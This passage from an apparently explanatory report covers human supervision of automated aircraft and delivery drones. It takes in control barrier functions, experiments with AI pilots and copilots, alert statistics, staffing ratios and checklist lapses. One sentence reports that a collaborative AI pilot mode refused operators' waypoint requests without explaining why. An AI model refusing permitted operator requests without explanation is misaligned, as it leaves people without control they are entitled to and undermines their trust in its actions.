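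In a simpler example with invented numbers, *h* is the distance to the edge of the zone in metres, and α(*h*) is one tenth of that distance per second. An air taxi flying straight at the zone at 50 metres per second satisfies the condition until it is 500 metres from the edge. At 200 metres, it may approach at no more than 20 metres per second, so to keep its speed it must have turned about 66 degrees away from the direct line. At the edge, it can fly only along the boundary or away from it. The calculation also has to allow for how fast the aircraft can turn.

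At every moment, the software looks for a command that satisfies the condition and is as close as possible to the controller's. If the controller's command is already safe, the software leaves it unchanged. Each forbidden zone adds a condition, and sometimes no command satisfies them all, for instance when two moving zones close in from both sides. The mathematical guarantee then no longer applies.

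### People paired with a protected AI pilot

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes a Georgia Tech experiment on how people work with such a system. In a simulated flight off the coast of San Diego, each participant classified ships while an AI pilot flew the aircraft. The aircraft took damage if it entered an enemy ship's weapon zone. Thirty people completed the study, and the researchers analysed data from 27, of whom 22 had no flight experience and only one had a pilot's licence.

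The AI pilot had four modes:

- **Waypoint:** it flew a set search pattern, and the person had to steer it around the weapon zones by choosing new waypoints.
- **Collaborative:** it treated the person's waypoints as requests and could refuse them.
- **Collision avoidance:** control barrier functions steered it around the zones, including on the way to a waypoint the person had chosen.
- **Search optimisation:** on request, it proposed a new search pattern for the person to accept or reject.

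Each person flew every mode twice, once with 10 ships moving at 5 knots and once with 20 ships at 15 knots. The 27 people flew eight trials each, for a total of 216, and the researchers varied the order to limit the effects of practice and fatigue.

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compares the waypoint and collision-avoidance modes in what appears to be the same experiment. With few ships, people took little damage in either mode. With many ships, collision avoidance reduced the damage but lengthened the mission. It also made results more consistent. On a score from 0 to 1 that weighted damage and time equally, the middle half of the results with many ships spanned 0.163 in waypoint mode and 0.057 with collision avoidance.

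The protection sometimes failed when many ships were present because the software could not find a command that satisfied every condition. The AI pilot then flew into a weapon zone without a warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the person noticed and rerouted it. The plot of damage scores includes five outliers that Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute to these failures, and it leaves out five other scores that were more extreme. Since each person flew this combination once, even five failures would be almost a fifth of the flights.

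People also seemed to follow the situation less well with collision avoidance. With many ships, 44.4% answered a question about the situation correctly in collision-avoidance mode, compared with 70.3% in waypoint mode. This is weak evidence of a loss of awareness, because each trial had only one question and it differed between the modes. The waypoint question asked people to estimate how many red ships had appeared, while the collision-avoidance question asked them to name the emptiest quarter of the search area, which may be harder to remember.

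Eye tracking showed no significant difference in how long people looked at the control station in the two modes, so any loss of awareness was not because they had stopped looking at the screen. Agbeyibor and colleagues report that, with many ships, people scored best on the situation questions in search-optimisation mode, and suggest that evaluating the AI pilot's proposals kept people involved. The collaborative mode caused the most frustration, because it refused requests without explaining why.

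A designer can address the silent failures without settling the question of awareness. The override program can detect when it has found no permissible command, then immediately raise an alert and start a fallback such as climbing or turning back. It would be better for the program to alert the pilot earlier, when the range of permissible commands is shrinking but some are still available. The program's failure to find a command also belongs on the monitoring list with other failures.

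### The Collins copilot

Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology built a software copilot for a NASA-funded project that ran from 2021 to 2023. It assisted a human pilot aboard a simulated AW609, a passenger aircraft whose rotors tilt between vertical and forward flight. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) based the rules for the copilot's behaviour on crew resource management. The copilot had to wait for the pilot to acknowledge what it reported, and the pilot had the final say. For example, if the copilot could detect an unreliable sensor, it had to show the pilot the problem and accept the pilot's decision on whether to keep using that sensor.

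In the first scenario, tall buildings disturb the aircraft's GPS position. The aircraft also gets its position from a laser scanner and from an inertial unit that tracks its movements. The copilot compares the three positions and treats a sensor as reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other, with limits that depend on the aircraft's height. When GPS disagrees with both other sensors, the copilot notifies the pilot and offers a position based on those two. The pilot then accepts or rejects the copilot's judgement.

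This rule can never mark exactly one sensor as reliable, because if A is close to B, then B is close to A. Like any majority vote, it can also reject a correct minority. If the laser scanner and the inertial unit had the same error, the copilot would report the correct GPS position as unreliable.

The second scenario tests the team when the human notices the problem first, rather than the software as in the first scenario. A damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the pilot calls off the landing. The copilot then brings up a checklist, repeats the GPS warning, calculates routes to other landing sites and recommends one with its reasons. The pilot accepts the recommendation or asks for alternatives.

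### What the Collins team proved

The proofs had two levels. At the first, the researchers modelled the pilot, the copilot and the sensors as components with stated duties, and proved that if each component does its duty, the team as a whole has certain properties. Two of the nine properties were:

- If the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the copilot does not switch to another.
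- If the sensor in use is unreliable, then the pilot disagreed with the warning, or the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

The model's key assumption is that the pilot answers every unreliable-sensor message at the next time step. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose this on a person, and they left late and missing answers for later work. The second property also allows an unreliable sensor to stay in use if the pilot wrongly rejects the warning, so the proof shows that the team follows the agreed procedure but not that the pilot's judgement is good.

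At the second level, the researchers checked the copilot program itself. They had written its rules in Soar, a system for building rule-based agents, and they built a translator to convert the rules for a *model checker*, a tool that searches a model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. They had to include some of the aircraft's physics, because without it the checker produced impossible cases, such as an aircraft at full throttle that never left the ground.

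The model and the program were designed in parallel, and the program lacked the model's concept of a "recommended sensor". Some of the model's requirements therefore had only approximate equivalents in the program, which leaves a gap in the argument that the program's rules keep the team safe.

The work found nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the assumed behaviour of the pilot. The copilot did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. It also lacked rules for handling the pilot's answer to a sensor warning and the pilot's choice after an aborted landing. A few successful simulator flights might not have exposed these failures of cross-checking.

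In one case, a translation error gave a variable the wrong type, so the checker "proved" properties it should have rejected. Similar errors could affect other proofs. A team can guard against them by including some statements it knows to be false and making sure the checker rejects them.

The team later revisited the assumption that the pilot would respond promptly. Davis writes in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team analysed a delayed response as a fault, the way engineers analyse a component failure.

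### An alert limit learned from a pilot

The Collins project also tried to fit the copilot's alerts to the individual pilot. Pilots may differ on whether they want an alert when the position sensors disagree by a few metres during a landing. The project used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its later choices according to the rewards it receives. The pilot's reaction to an alert, or to the lack of one, determined the reward.

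The "pilot" was a script that gave prepared responses. The program chose between rules using preference values, which are scores and not distances between sensor readings. Over 50 trials, these values settled at about 1.70 for the rule that raised an alert and about −1.60 for the rule that did not, according to Neogi and colleagues. Both were stable after about 35 trials.

The result depended on the starting values for the learning. There was no firm criterion for when to stop it, a decision Neogi and colleagues call "more an art than a science". False alarms fell when the program learned separate preferences for different kinds of sensor error and different phases of flight. This makes sense because an error that is harmless in cruise may matter just above a landing pad.

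A real pilot may be tired, distracted or mistaken, and so less consistent than a scripted one. If pilots dismiss alerts because they are busy, the software could learn to withhold alerts they need. A designer could let the software learn only within fixed bounds, so that a pilot can ask for earlier warnings but can never switch off the last one. Davis reports that the team proved each of the copilot's requirements again after adding the learning function. Such a proof can show that the copilot still follows its rules, but trials with people are needed to find out whether the learned limit suits real pilots.

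Some detectors learn what to look for as well as when to alert. A *learned anomaly detector* builds a statistical model of normal flights from past recordings and flags flights that depart from it. It might flag a battery whose current is slightly high and whose voltage is slightly low, even if both readings are within limits. But it can also flag unusual flights that are safe and miss dangerous flights that look normal. A detector trained in summer may flag every flight on a cold morning, and one trained on a fleet with worn batteries may treat wear as normal.

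Neogi and colleagues warned in 2025 that limited training data may not cover all the conditions in which an aircraft will operate, and that a learned component may stop meeting its specification in conditions the data do not cover. They also say that people have difficulty acting on opaque, unexplained decisions. Rule-based agents are easier to analyse than such statistical models, and research on them continues. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026), for example, cites two later papers by members of the Collins team on systems that learn.

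### How often an alert is right

Most alerts can be false when real problems are rare, as in the day of 30 missions. In an illustrative example, one flight in 1,000 has a bad battery. A check flags 95% of the bad batteries and 5% of the good ones.

In 100,000 flights there are 100 bad batteries, and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 good ones, which is 4,995. Of the 5,090 alerts, only 95 are right, or about 2%. In general,

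*share of alerts that are right = dp ÷ [dp + f(1 − p)]*

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of flights with the problem. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Check, per 100,000 flights | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| False alarm rate cut to 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
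| False alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Used only on old batteries, of which 1 in 50 is bad | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |

Detecting every bad battery would barely change the share of alerts that are correct. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more, and so would using the check where bad batteries are more common. A pilot who ignored every alert from the original check would be right 98 times in 100, but would also send out all 95 bad batteries the check had found.

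A second, different test can filter out most of the false alerts. Suppose every flagged drone makes a short test hover that detects 90% of bad batteries and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. About 86 bad and 100 good batteries then fail both tests, so 46% of the final alerts are right. However, nine or ten of the bad batteries that the first check found pass the hover test. The calculation assumes that the two tests make their errors independently.

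The designer also has to choose the limit that triggers an alert, for example a predicted energy margin below a set number of watt-hours. A higher limit catches more bad batteries but also stops more good ones. These rates are also invented.

| Alert when the margin is below | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Bad batteries missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Wh | 70% | 0.5% | 30 | 500 |
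| 30 Wh | 95% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 |
| 60 Wh | 99% | 20% | 1 | 19,980 |

Moving from 10 to 30 Wh prevents 25 misses but adds about 4,500 false alerts, or 180 for each miss prevented. If checking a false alert takes two minutes, that is six hours of work for each bad battery kept on the ground. Moving from 30 to 60 Wh prevents only four more misses, and each requires about 125 hours of checking. An operator might accept the first change and reject the second, or look for a measurement that reduces both misses and false alerts.

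When a program checks continuously, a small false alarm rate per check can produce a much higher rate per flight. A program that checks every second makes 1,200 checks in a 20-minute flight. If each check had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 11% of flights would have at least one. The designer can require a problem to persist for several seconds before the program raises an alert. This prevents false alarms from brief sensor errors, but the wait uses part of the time budget.

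### When an alert is worth an interruption

Even a correct alert can do harm if it distracts the pilot from something more urgent. Wilkins and colleagues therefore distinguish the value of information from the *value of an alert*. Information is valuable if it helps someone make a decision. The value of an alert also depends on the benefits and harms of interrupting that person now.

A message's value as news does not determine whether it is worth an interruption. News of a small delay may be useful but not worth interrupting a pilot who is handling an emergency. A reminder of a fact the pilot learned an hour ago has little value as news, but it may be worth an interruption just before a decision that depends on that fact.

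Wilkins and colleagues did not try to calculate this value exactly, because a program has no reliable figures for a person's options or state of mind. Their software estimated it from rules and sorted alerts into four levels of priority. It used several methods to avoid repetition:

- It ignored small deviations. By default, a team member had to be 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of position.
- After an alert, it held back similar ones about the same object for 90 seconds if they concerned an enemy and 120 seconds if they concerned a team member.
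- It repeated an alert if the problem had become significantly worse.
- It stopped counting an alert as known after 12 minutes, since the user might have forgotten it.
- It combined related alerts about several members of a unit into one.

Users could change these settings, and the plan could also specify different ones, such as a shorter allowed delay for a tightly coordinated operation. A drone operator would need different values, because a twelve-minute memory span is reasonable for a battle lasting hours, but a delivery may take less time than that.

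Another rule based on the time budget is that a drone should alert its pilot immediately if waiting would leave too little time for a remedy. In a hypothetical case, a headwind is draining a drone's battery, and the pilot will be busy for 30 seconds with another aircraft's landing. As before, the pilot and the drone need 50 seconds to respond. If the drone will pass its last suitable landing site in four minutes, the alert can wait until the other aircraft has landed. If it will pass the site in 60 seconds, the alert has to come immediately, because waiting would leave only 30 seconds to respond.

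Wilkins and colleagues tested their software in a detailed simulation of an army operation. During the busiest 90 minutes, it received more than 45,000 events. The version serving the battalion's commander issued 78 alerts over the whole 13.5-hour scenario, 73 of them in those 90 minutes. The researchers and their military experts judged that it had reported every important situation and that fewer than 10% of the alerts were unwanted. None of the unwanted alerts had the highest priority.

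The paper contrasts this with a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because an alert can be unwanted without being false, and people involved in the project judged the alerts from a single simulated scenario. Still, the result shows that a program can filter a large stream of events to a list that experts find useful. In the busiest period, the software produced an alert every 74 seconds on average. If each took a drone pilot 25 seconds to understand, alerts at that rate would fill about a third of the pilot's time, even if every alert was useful.

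## Deciding how many aircraft one person can watch

A remote pilot with one aircraft can watch it most of the time. With thirty, the pilot has about two seconds a minute for each, and nearly everything on the screens is normal. Researchers disagree about whether people can monitor well under these conditions, and their answers lead to different ways of staffing a control room.

### The dispute over human monitoring

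Amy Pritchett thinks people are bad at monitoring. "It is hard to just sit and stare at this thing," she said, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She added that supervisors often cannot see enough of what the automation is doing.

In a 1951 report, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines, and what machines do better than people, as a guide to designing air traffic control. Neogi and colleagues read the report as faulting only *passive* monitoring. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date because sensors and computers now exceed people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to people. Neogi and colleagues object that such lists treat human strengths and weaknesses as fixed, regardless of how the job is designed, and offer no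 theory of why people perform well or badly.

A better task or display should let the same person notice more if the job is badly designed. But if human attention is the limit, a new display won't help much, and a designer should have software do the monitoring.

In a classic experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and reporting the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. They had nothing to do but wait, so the result fits both Pritchett's description of the supervisor's job and the narrower claim about passive monitoring.

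Research on drones is also mixed. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) cites studies in which operators lost track of the situation when they were mentally tired after long missions with few breaks, or when automation had turned them into monitors. It also cites work in which cooperative tasks, such as confirming the software's decisions, improved awareness. Its own field study compared levels of automation, not numbers of aircraft. Two pilots flew medical delivery drones in New York State, making 16 flights within sight and three beyond it with more automation. Observers gave the pilots top ratings for awareness on all three flights beyond sight. However, no flight lasted longer than 23 minutes, the weather was always good, and the researchers did not test whether the pilots would notice a failure.

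Nobody seems to have measured attention over a full shift of watching delivery drones. The experiments with people are much shorter. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study for the FAA by ASSURE, a group of American universities, modelled shifts of up to ten hours but listed the effects of boredom and long watches in drone delivery as a gap in the evidence.

### Ten pilots with and without an assistant

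*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, reports a NASA experiment that tested whether a design change helps the same people notice more. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire, in four runs of about 15 minutes each.

In two of the runs, a software assistant showed a score from 0 to 100 for the risk to the mission, with a small graph of the last four minutes. If the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a remedy, such as sending a drone home, and selected it on the screen so that the pilot only had to confirm it. The pilot could type "why" to get the reason. In the other two runs, the pilots could see the battery and weather information and had the same commands, but they had to find problems themselves. The researchers varied which version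 came first.

| Event | Acted without the assistant | Acted with it | Average time to first action, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone's battery drains too fast | 2 of 10 pilots | 10 of 10 | 78 s and 43 s |
| Poor visibility affects all four drones | 5 of 10 pilots | 10 of 10 | 67 s and 34 s |

The times leave out pilots who never acted, so they understate the difference. The 43-second figure also covers only five of the ten pilots.

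Dulchinos and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no significant difference in objective performance. But the results for the battery fault are unlikely to be due to chance. Eight pilots acted on the fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted on it only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur in about one in 128 such experiments. The evidence for the weather is much weaker, since five pilots changed and the probability is one in 16.

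The pilots' ratings did not reflect any of this. Average workload scores were 20.9 with the assistant and 22.4 without it, and average awareness scores were 27.3 and 27.4 out of 46. Seven of the ten pilots said the version without the assistant gave them the information they needed, although eight had failed to act on the battery fault. A pilot who has not noticed a fault has no extra work to report and no reason to feel badly informed.

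Both sides of the dispute can cite this experiment. Unaided pilots, most of whom also had experience in crewed aircraft, overlooked a failing battery while watching only four drones for 15 minutes, as Pritchett would expect. When the design was changed to include software that pointed out the problem, the same pilots acted every time, as Neogi and colleagues would expect. But the researchers had scripted the software's messages, so it never missed a fault or raised a false alarm. A real assistant would do both, and pilots who had seen many false alerts might not respond to all the correct ones.

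### Lower workload without better results

Another NASA simulation showed the reverse pattern. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) studied pilots managing several delivery drones when a sudden airspace closure forced some of the drones to change route at the same time. They varied how many drones the closure affected and how much the software helped. Because of the pandemic, the pilots gave spoken orders from home or elsewhere to a researcher who worked the controls in the laboratory.

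With automated help, the pilots rerouted their drones faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly lower workload. Nearly all of them avoided the closed airspace in every condition, so the help made no significant difference there. Pilots had more trouble with high ground on the new route, which often meant sending a drone more than one new plan.

The assistant in the wildfire experiment changed what pilots caught without changing their workload. In the delivery experiment, automation changed their workload but had no effect on their success. An operator who wants to know whether pilots will notice a failure needs to test that directly, because a questionnaire about effort doesn't measure it.

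Low workload can be a sign of inattention. When ASSURE's researchers modelled a supervisor whose mind wandered for 30 seconds or two minutes, they reduced the supervisor's workload by 10% and made each visual scan of the drones take 10% or 50% longer. A staffing rule that permitted more aircraft whenever workload was low could therefore assign more aircraft to a supervisor who had stopped paying attention.

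### From 30 drones to 76

Delivery companies want each pilot to watch far more than four drones. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing in a simulation of its service around Dallas. Wing's drones take orders and deliver parcels without a pilot's help. The pilot watches mainly for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and can stop further drones from leaving. The pilot can also order drones to land immediately, but this happens very rarely and the researchers left it out of the trials.

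Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions on the same day. On average, about 27 to 31 drones were in the air in the first session and 76 in the second. In two ten-minute periods of each session, one or two crewed aircraft approached. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their heart rate, breathing, voices and forearm muscle activity. An algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, on which the researchers counted 60 or more as overload and less than 20 as underload. Average workload was about 29 in both sessions.

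Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that additional drones harm a pilot's performance. Their design can't support such a strong conclusion. All six pilots had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, so learning may have hidden an effect of fleet size. Many of them said they had not known what to expect in the first session. The sample was also small, with all six pilots from one company, and their drones needed very little input from them.

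The trials did include a problem that the pilots had to notice. About 52 minutes into each session, the researchers replaced the displayed airport weather report with one that should have made the pilot pause deliveries. In the first session, the reported wind rose from 12 to 22 knots, which appeared as a few changed digits in a line of coded text. After more than two minutes, four of the six pilots had not reacted, and after more than five minutes, three still had not. In the second session, with more than twice as many drones, only one pilot took that long.

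These delays barely affected the overall scores. The pilots answered more than 92% of the awareness questions correctly, but only two of the 18 questions in each session depended on noticing the new weather. A pilot who missed it completely could still score 16 out of 18, or 89%.

Fleet size probably doesn't explain why pilots missed the weather updates, since most of the misses came with the smaller fleet. Practice probably helped in the second session. The instructions may have helped too, because the researchers began telling pilots roughly when to expect an update only after the first two pilots had taken part. The display probably also contributed to the misses. In the first session, only 2% or 3% of the pilots' glances went to the weather report, which was in coded text, and they had to compare the wind with the drones' limits themselves. Estimated workload had also fallen during the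 quiet periods, so the pilots may have been less alert by then, but the trials cannot separate this from the other causes.

### What the workload models predict

Adams and colleagues also calculated the workload that a model would predict for these sessions. The part of the model for watching the drones was

*w = a(1 + r ln n)*

where *w* is the workload, *n* the number of drones, *a* the workload of watching one drone and *r* the rate at which workload grows. They set *r* to 0.5. The logarithm represents an assumption that people scan a crowded display more efficiently than a nearly empty one, so each further drone adds less work than the one before.

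This equation raises workload by about 18% when the number of drones increases from 29 to 76, whereas a model that added the same amount of work for every drone would multiply it by 2.6. Even so, the equation put the pilots far into overload, with workload scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, while the sensor-based workload estimates stayed near 29. An operator who had used the equation to set a staffing limit would have rejected both fleet sizes. The sensor figures are estimates too, so the disagreement does not prove that they were right, but the pilots also rated their own workload as low.

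The ASSURE study used the same modelling software and also assumed logarithmic growth. It had no human participants, because the project dropped its planned human trials in 2021 to make room for more modelling. The researchers simulated one supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones in 8,875 runs that included no failures, then in 11,700 more that included a lost command link, a mid-air collision or an emergency in the airspace.

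The number of drones in the air and the number launched together had the most reliable effects on workload, although most effects were small. The length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference, largely because the supervisor in the model did not become less capable during a shift. This result is therefore not a reason to cut breaks.

An emergency in the airspace could lower the supervisor's workload, because the procedure grounded some of the drones or passed them to someone else. A lost link or a collision raised the workload if the supervisor had to deal with it. The model did not include two emergencies at once, or one that led to another.

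Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess modelled a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a city, and reported in 2025 that the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload. Other visual and mental demands seemed to explain more of the changes in workload. Two of these researchers also worked on the trials with Wing's pilots, so this is not fully independent support for the finding.

Of these studies, only the wildfire experiment and the Wing trials tested whether people noticed a problem, and only the Wing trials also varied the number of aircraft. Fleet size and practice changed together in the Wing trials, so nobody can yet tell from them how the chance of noticing a fault depends on fleet size.

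### Why the ratio of people to aircraft is a weak measure

A ratio such as one person to 30 aircraft doesn't show how much work each aircraft needs. ASSURE's researchers also modelled a supervisor whose drones dropped burning spheres to start controlled fires along a ridge. This supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones, though the researchers suspect that the model overstated the workload. The work differs from delivery because the fire drones have to coordinate with one another, and the supervisor has to adjust their tasks and talk to people on the ground.

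The limit depends strongly on how much attention each drone needs. If each drone needs 20 seconds of a pilot's attention every ten minutes, 30 drones will take up all of the pilot's time. If better software reduces this to 20 seconds an hour, the number rises to 180. Both numbers are upper limits, because they leave no time for watching and assume that requests arrive one at a time, evenly spaced.

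The ratio also doesn't show whether people can help one another. Suppose every drone needs a person 1% of the time, at random, and a person can deal with only one drone at a time. Three pilots who each watch 20 drones have the same ratio as three pilots who share 60.

| Arrangement | Share of the time when a drone has to wait for a pilot |
|---|---|
| Three pilots, each limited to their own 20 drones | 5% |
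| Three pilots who share all 60 drones | 0.3% |

Sharing works better because a free pilot can take a request while a colleague is busy. The calculation leaves out the work of handing over a drone, since the pilot who takes it needs to know where it is and what has already gone wrong. Neogi and colleagues recommend giving such teams tools for sharing tasks and for communicating by voice or text, whichever suits what else they are doing. They also recommend that displays give operators enough to do, because people with too little to do may respond slowly.

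The number of drones one supervisor can watch can depend on which other staff are on duty. Industry experts told ASSURE's researchers to expect each drone to have an unexpected event about once a week, or about 14 events a day for a fleet of 100. They expected the drones' own software to handle most of these events. The researchers proposed a specialist who takes over the events that need a person, so that the ordinary supervisors can keep watching the rest of the fleet. A *watch supervisor* would check whether the ordinary supervisors were paying attention. With these extra staff, an operator might safely give each ordinary supervisor more drones, but the company's true ratio of drones to people would have to include everyone on duty.

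All these calculations become unreliable when one cause affects many aircraft. In slides from about 2022, NASA researchers distinguished a single event that affects several vehicles from several separate events, and listed staffing for sudden peaks in workload as an unsolved problem.

### One weather change and thirty drones

In this invented case, a pilot has 30 drones in the air when a line of strong gusts approaches. Each drone must finish turning towards a safe landing site within 240 seconds. After noticing the warning, the pilot needs 20 seconds to understand it, then 20 seconds to choose and send a command to each drone. Each drone takes another 20 seconds to turn.

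A pilot who notices after 20 seconds has 240 − 20 − 20 − 20 = 180 seconds left to give commands, enough for nine drones. A pilot who notices after 130 seconds has 70 seconds left, enough for three. In their first session, most of the Wing pilots had still not reacted after 130 seconds.

The pilot might also have a 30-second group command that sends drones back to the depot together. It would work for 24 of the drones, but the other six don't have enough energy to fly home against the wind, and each needs a different landing site.

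| Arrangement | Drones too late if the pilot notices after 20 s | Drones too late if the pilot notices after 130 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 drones, one command each | 21 | 27 |
| 10 drones, one command each | 1 | 7 |
| 30 drones, a group command for 24 and then one command each for six | 0 | 4 |
| The same, with a second pilot who starts on the six at once | 0 | 1 |

When pilots are slow to notice problems, a pilot with 30 drones and a group command leaves fewer drones in danger than a pilot with ten drones and no group command. A regulator who looked only at the number of drones per pilot would prefer the second arrangement. The wildfire experiment gives some practical support for group commands. One order sent all four drones home from bad weather, while dealing with one failing battery took two orders, one to bring the drone back and another to give its route to a different drone.

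Noticing a problem sooner helps in every arrangement in the table. Software that compared the forecast wind with the drones' limits could alert the pilot early, or stop new departures by itself while the pilot dealt with the drones already in the air. Planning each drone's diversion before take-off would also help, because the pilot would then only have to confirm six diversions if the wind changed.

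A group command also has side effects. If the depot has four landing pads and each can accept one drone a minute, 24 returning drones need six minutes to land, and the last ones need enough energy to wait.

The second pilot may not be available, either. Drones in the same region face the same weather, so all 60 in the earlier example could need help in the same minute, and the 0.3% would no longer apply. The operator could keep a pilot on duty with no drones to watch, or ask for help from a control room in a region with different weather. Both options cost money even on days when the extra help isn't needed, so it is tempting to plan for the average day.

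An operator can turn this calculation into a limit by listing the events that could affect the whole fleet, such as a change of wind, a failure of satellite navigation or the loss of the traffic service provider. The limit is then the largest number of drones that the people on duty can bring to safety in the worst of these events. The time they take to notice an event should come from tests in which they don't know it is coming.

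### What the rules allow

In the United States, 14 CFR 107.35 prohibits one person from operating more than one small drone at once. Operators can ask the FAA for a waiver, which it grants or denies case by case. Neogi and colleagues expect operations with little inherent risk to be the easiest to get approved, and larger or riskier ones to follow as regulators gain confidence in the technology.

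The proposed Part 108, still not final on 3 December 2026, would replace some of this case-by-case work for flights beyond the operator's sight. Its flight coordinator may oversee many aircraft. The operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, would therefore need evidence that the coordinator can notice a problem in time and that the workload is tolerable.

The European Union also decides most such cases individually. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, flights beyond the pilot's sight generally belong to the "specific" category. Operators in this category usually need an authorisation from a national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. A 2020 amendment added standard scenarios that let operators make certain lower-risk flights after submitting a declaration. These scenarios allow each remote pilot only one drone at a time, so a company that wants one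 pilot to supervise several must apply for an authorisation.

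## Making sure checks are done and their findings acted on

The four battery checks at the depot protect a flight only if people keep doing them after weeks in which every battery has passed. Anyone who finds a weak battery then has to reach someone who can ground the drone.

### Why people skip checks

Neogi and colleagues pointed out that a late departure brings complaints at once, while a missed check usually goes unnoticed. Suppose a loader handles 40 departures a day, checking the battery latch takes 15 seconds, and one latch in 2,000 is open. Skipping the check saves ten minutes a day, and on average 50 working days pass before an open latch gets through, during which skipping seems harmless to the loader.

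In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) studied how airline crews check their work on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the company's written procedures, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight, of which only 18% were caught and corrected.

| Type of deviation | Counted | Caught |
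|---|---|---|
| Operating the aircraft, such as setting systems or entering a route | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring, such as callouts and verifications | 391 | 22 (6%) |

Not all of these deviations were mistakes, since a pilot might reasonably delay a callout to listen to a controller. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses, so Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities. The catch rate was low partly because Berman recorded many trivial deviations. Crews caught 36% of errors in an earlier study of airline flights and 63% in a simulator study. Only one observer could ride on each flight, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same deviations.

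Crews or controllers corrected 25 of 33 lapses in coordination between crew and controller, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. A misunderstood instruction tends to produce a visible problem or a puzzled reply, while an omitted verification leaves no trace unless the item was wrong. In a closer look at 31 of the flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect, and about 9% put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system. Dismukes and Berman think pilots' checking habits can erode without their noticing, because they get no feedback when they check carelessly.

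People can also look at a switch and see the setting they expect. In August 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressurisation set to manual. They had missed the setting during their preflight preparation and in two checklists. After takeoff, they apparently mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different one. The pilots passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died.

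An alert can weaken the check it was meant to support. Airline pilots have to call out "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levels off, and a chime sounds at about the same moment. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the call about a third of the time, often by speaking only after the chime. The chime depends on the altitude someone entered, so it cannot replace a person who compares the altimeter with the clearance. Remote pilots who get a reliable low-battery alert may likewise stop working out the energy margin themselves, which would leave them unprotected if the software has the wrong battery capacity.

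### How pilots monitor automation

Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) conclude in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that telling pilots to remain vigilant will not be effective. They cite research in which performance on a sustained-attention task declined within 15 minutes, even without interruptions. Pilots also get tired, daydream and have other work to do. The paper's review of eye-tracking studies found no pattern of glances across the whole flight deck that distinguishes expert pilots.

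*A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2020), by the same three researchers, describes the skill differently, as a cycle in which the pilot asks a question about the flight, works out where to find the evidence, and judges what the answer means for action. The pilot draws on *mental models*, which are general knowledge of how things such as the autopilot or the weather behave, and combines them with current observations to form a *situation model*, an understanding of this flight at this moment. A pilot with a good situation model expects a particular value before looking at a display, and seeing a different one leads the pilot to ask the next question.

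Suppose a drone should have 62% of its charge left when it crosses a river, but the display shows 55%. A remote pilot who only checks that the charge is above a 30% minimum will move on to the next drone, while one who expected 62% will ask what used the extra energy. The pilot can compare the drone's airspeed with its groundspeed to see whether the headwind is stronger than forecast. If it isn't, the parcel or the battery is more likely the cause, and the pilot has to decide whether the drone can still get home.

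According to Mumaw and colleagues, a skilled pilot also uses the situation model to judge which readings matter now, what might go wrong next, and when it will be too late to act. Between readings, the pilot has to decide whether the current task is finished and which to take up next. A pilot absorbed in one puzzling drone may monitor it well but neglect the others.

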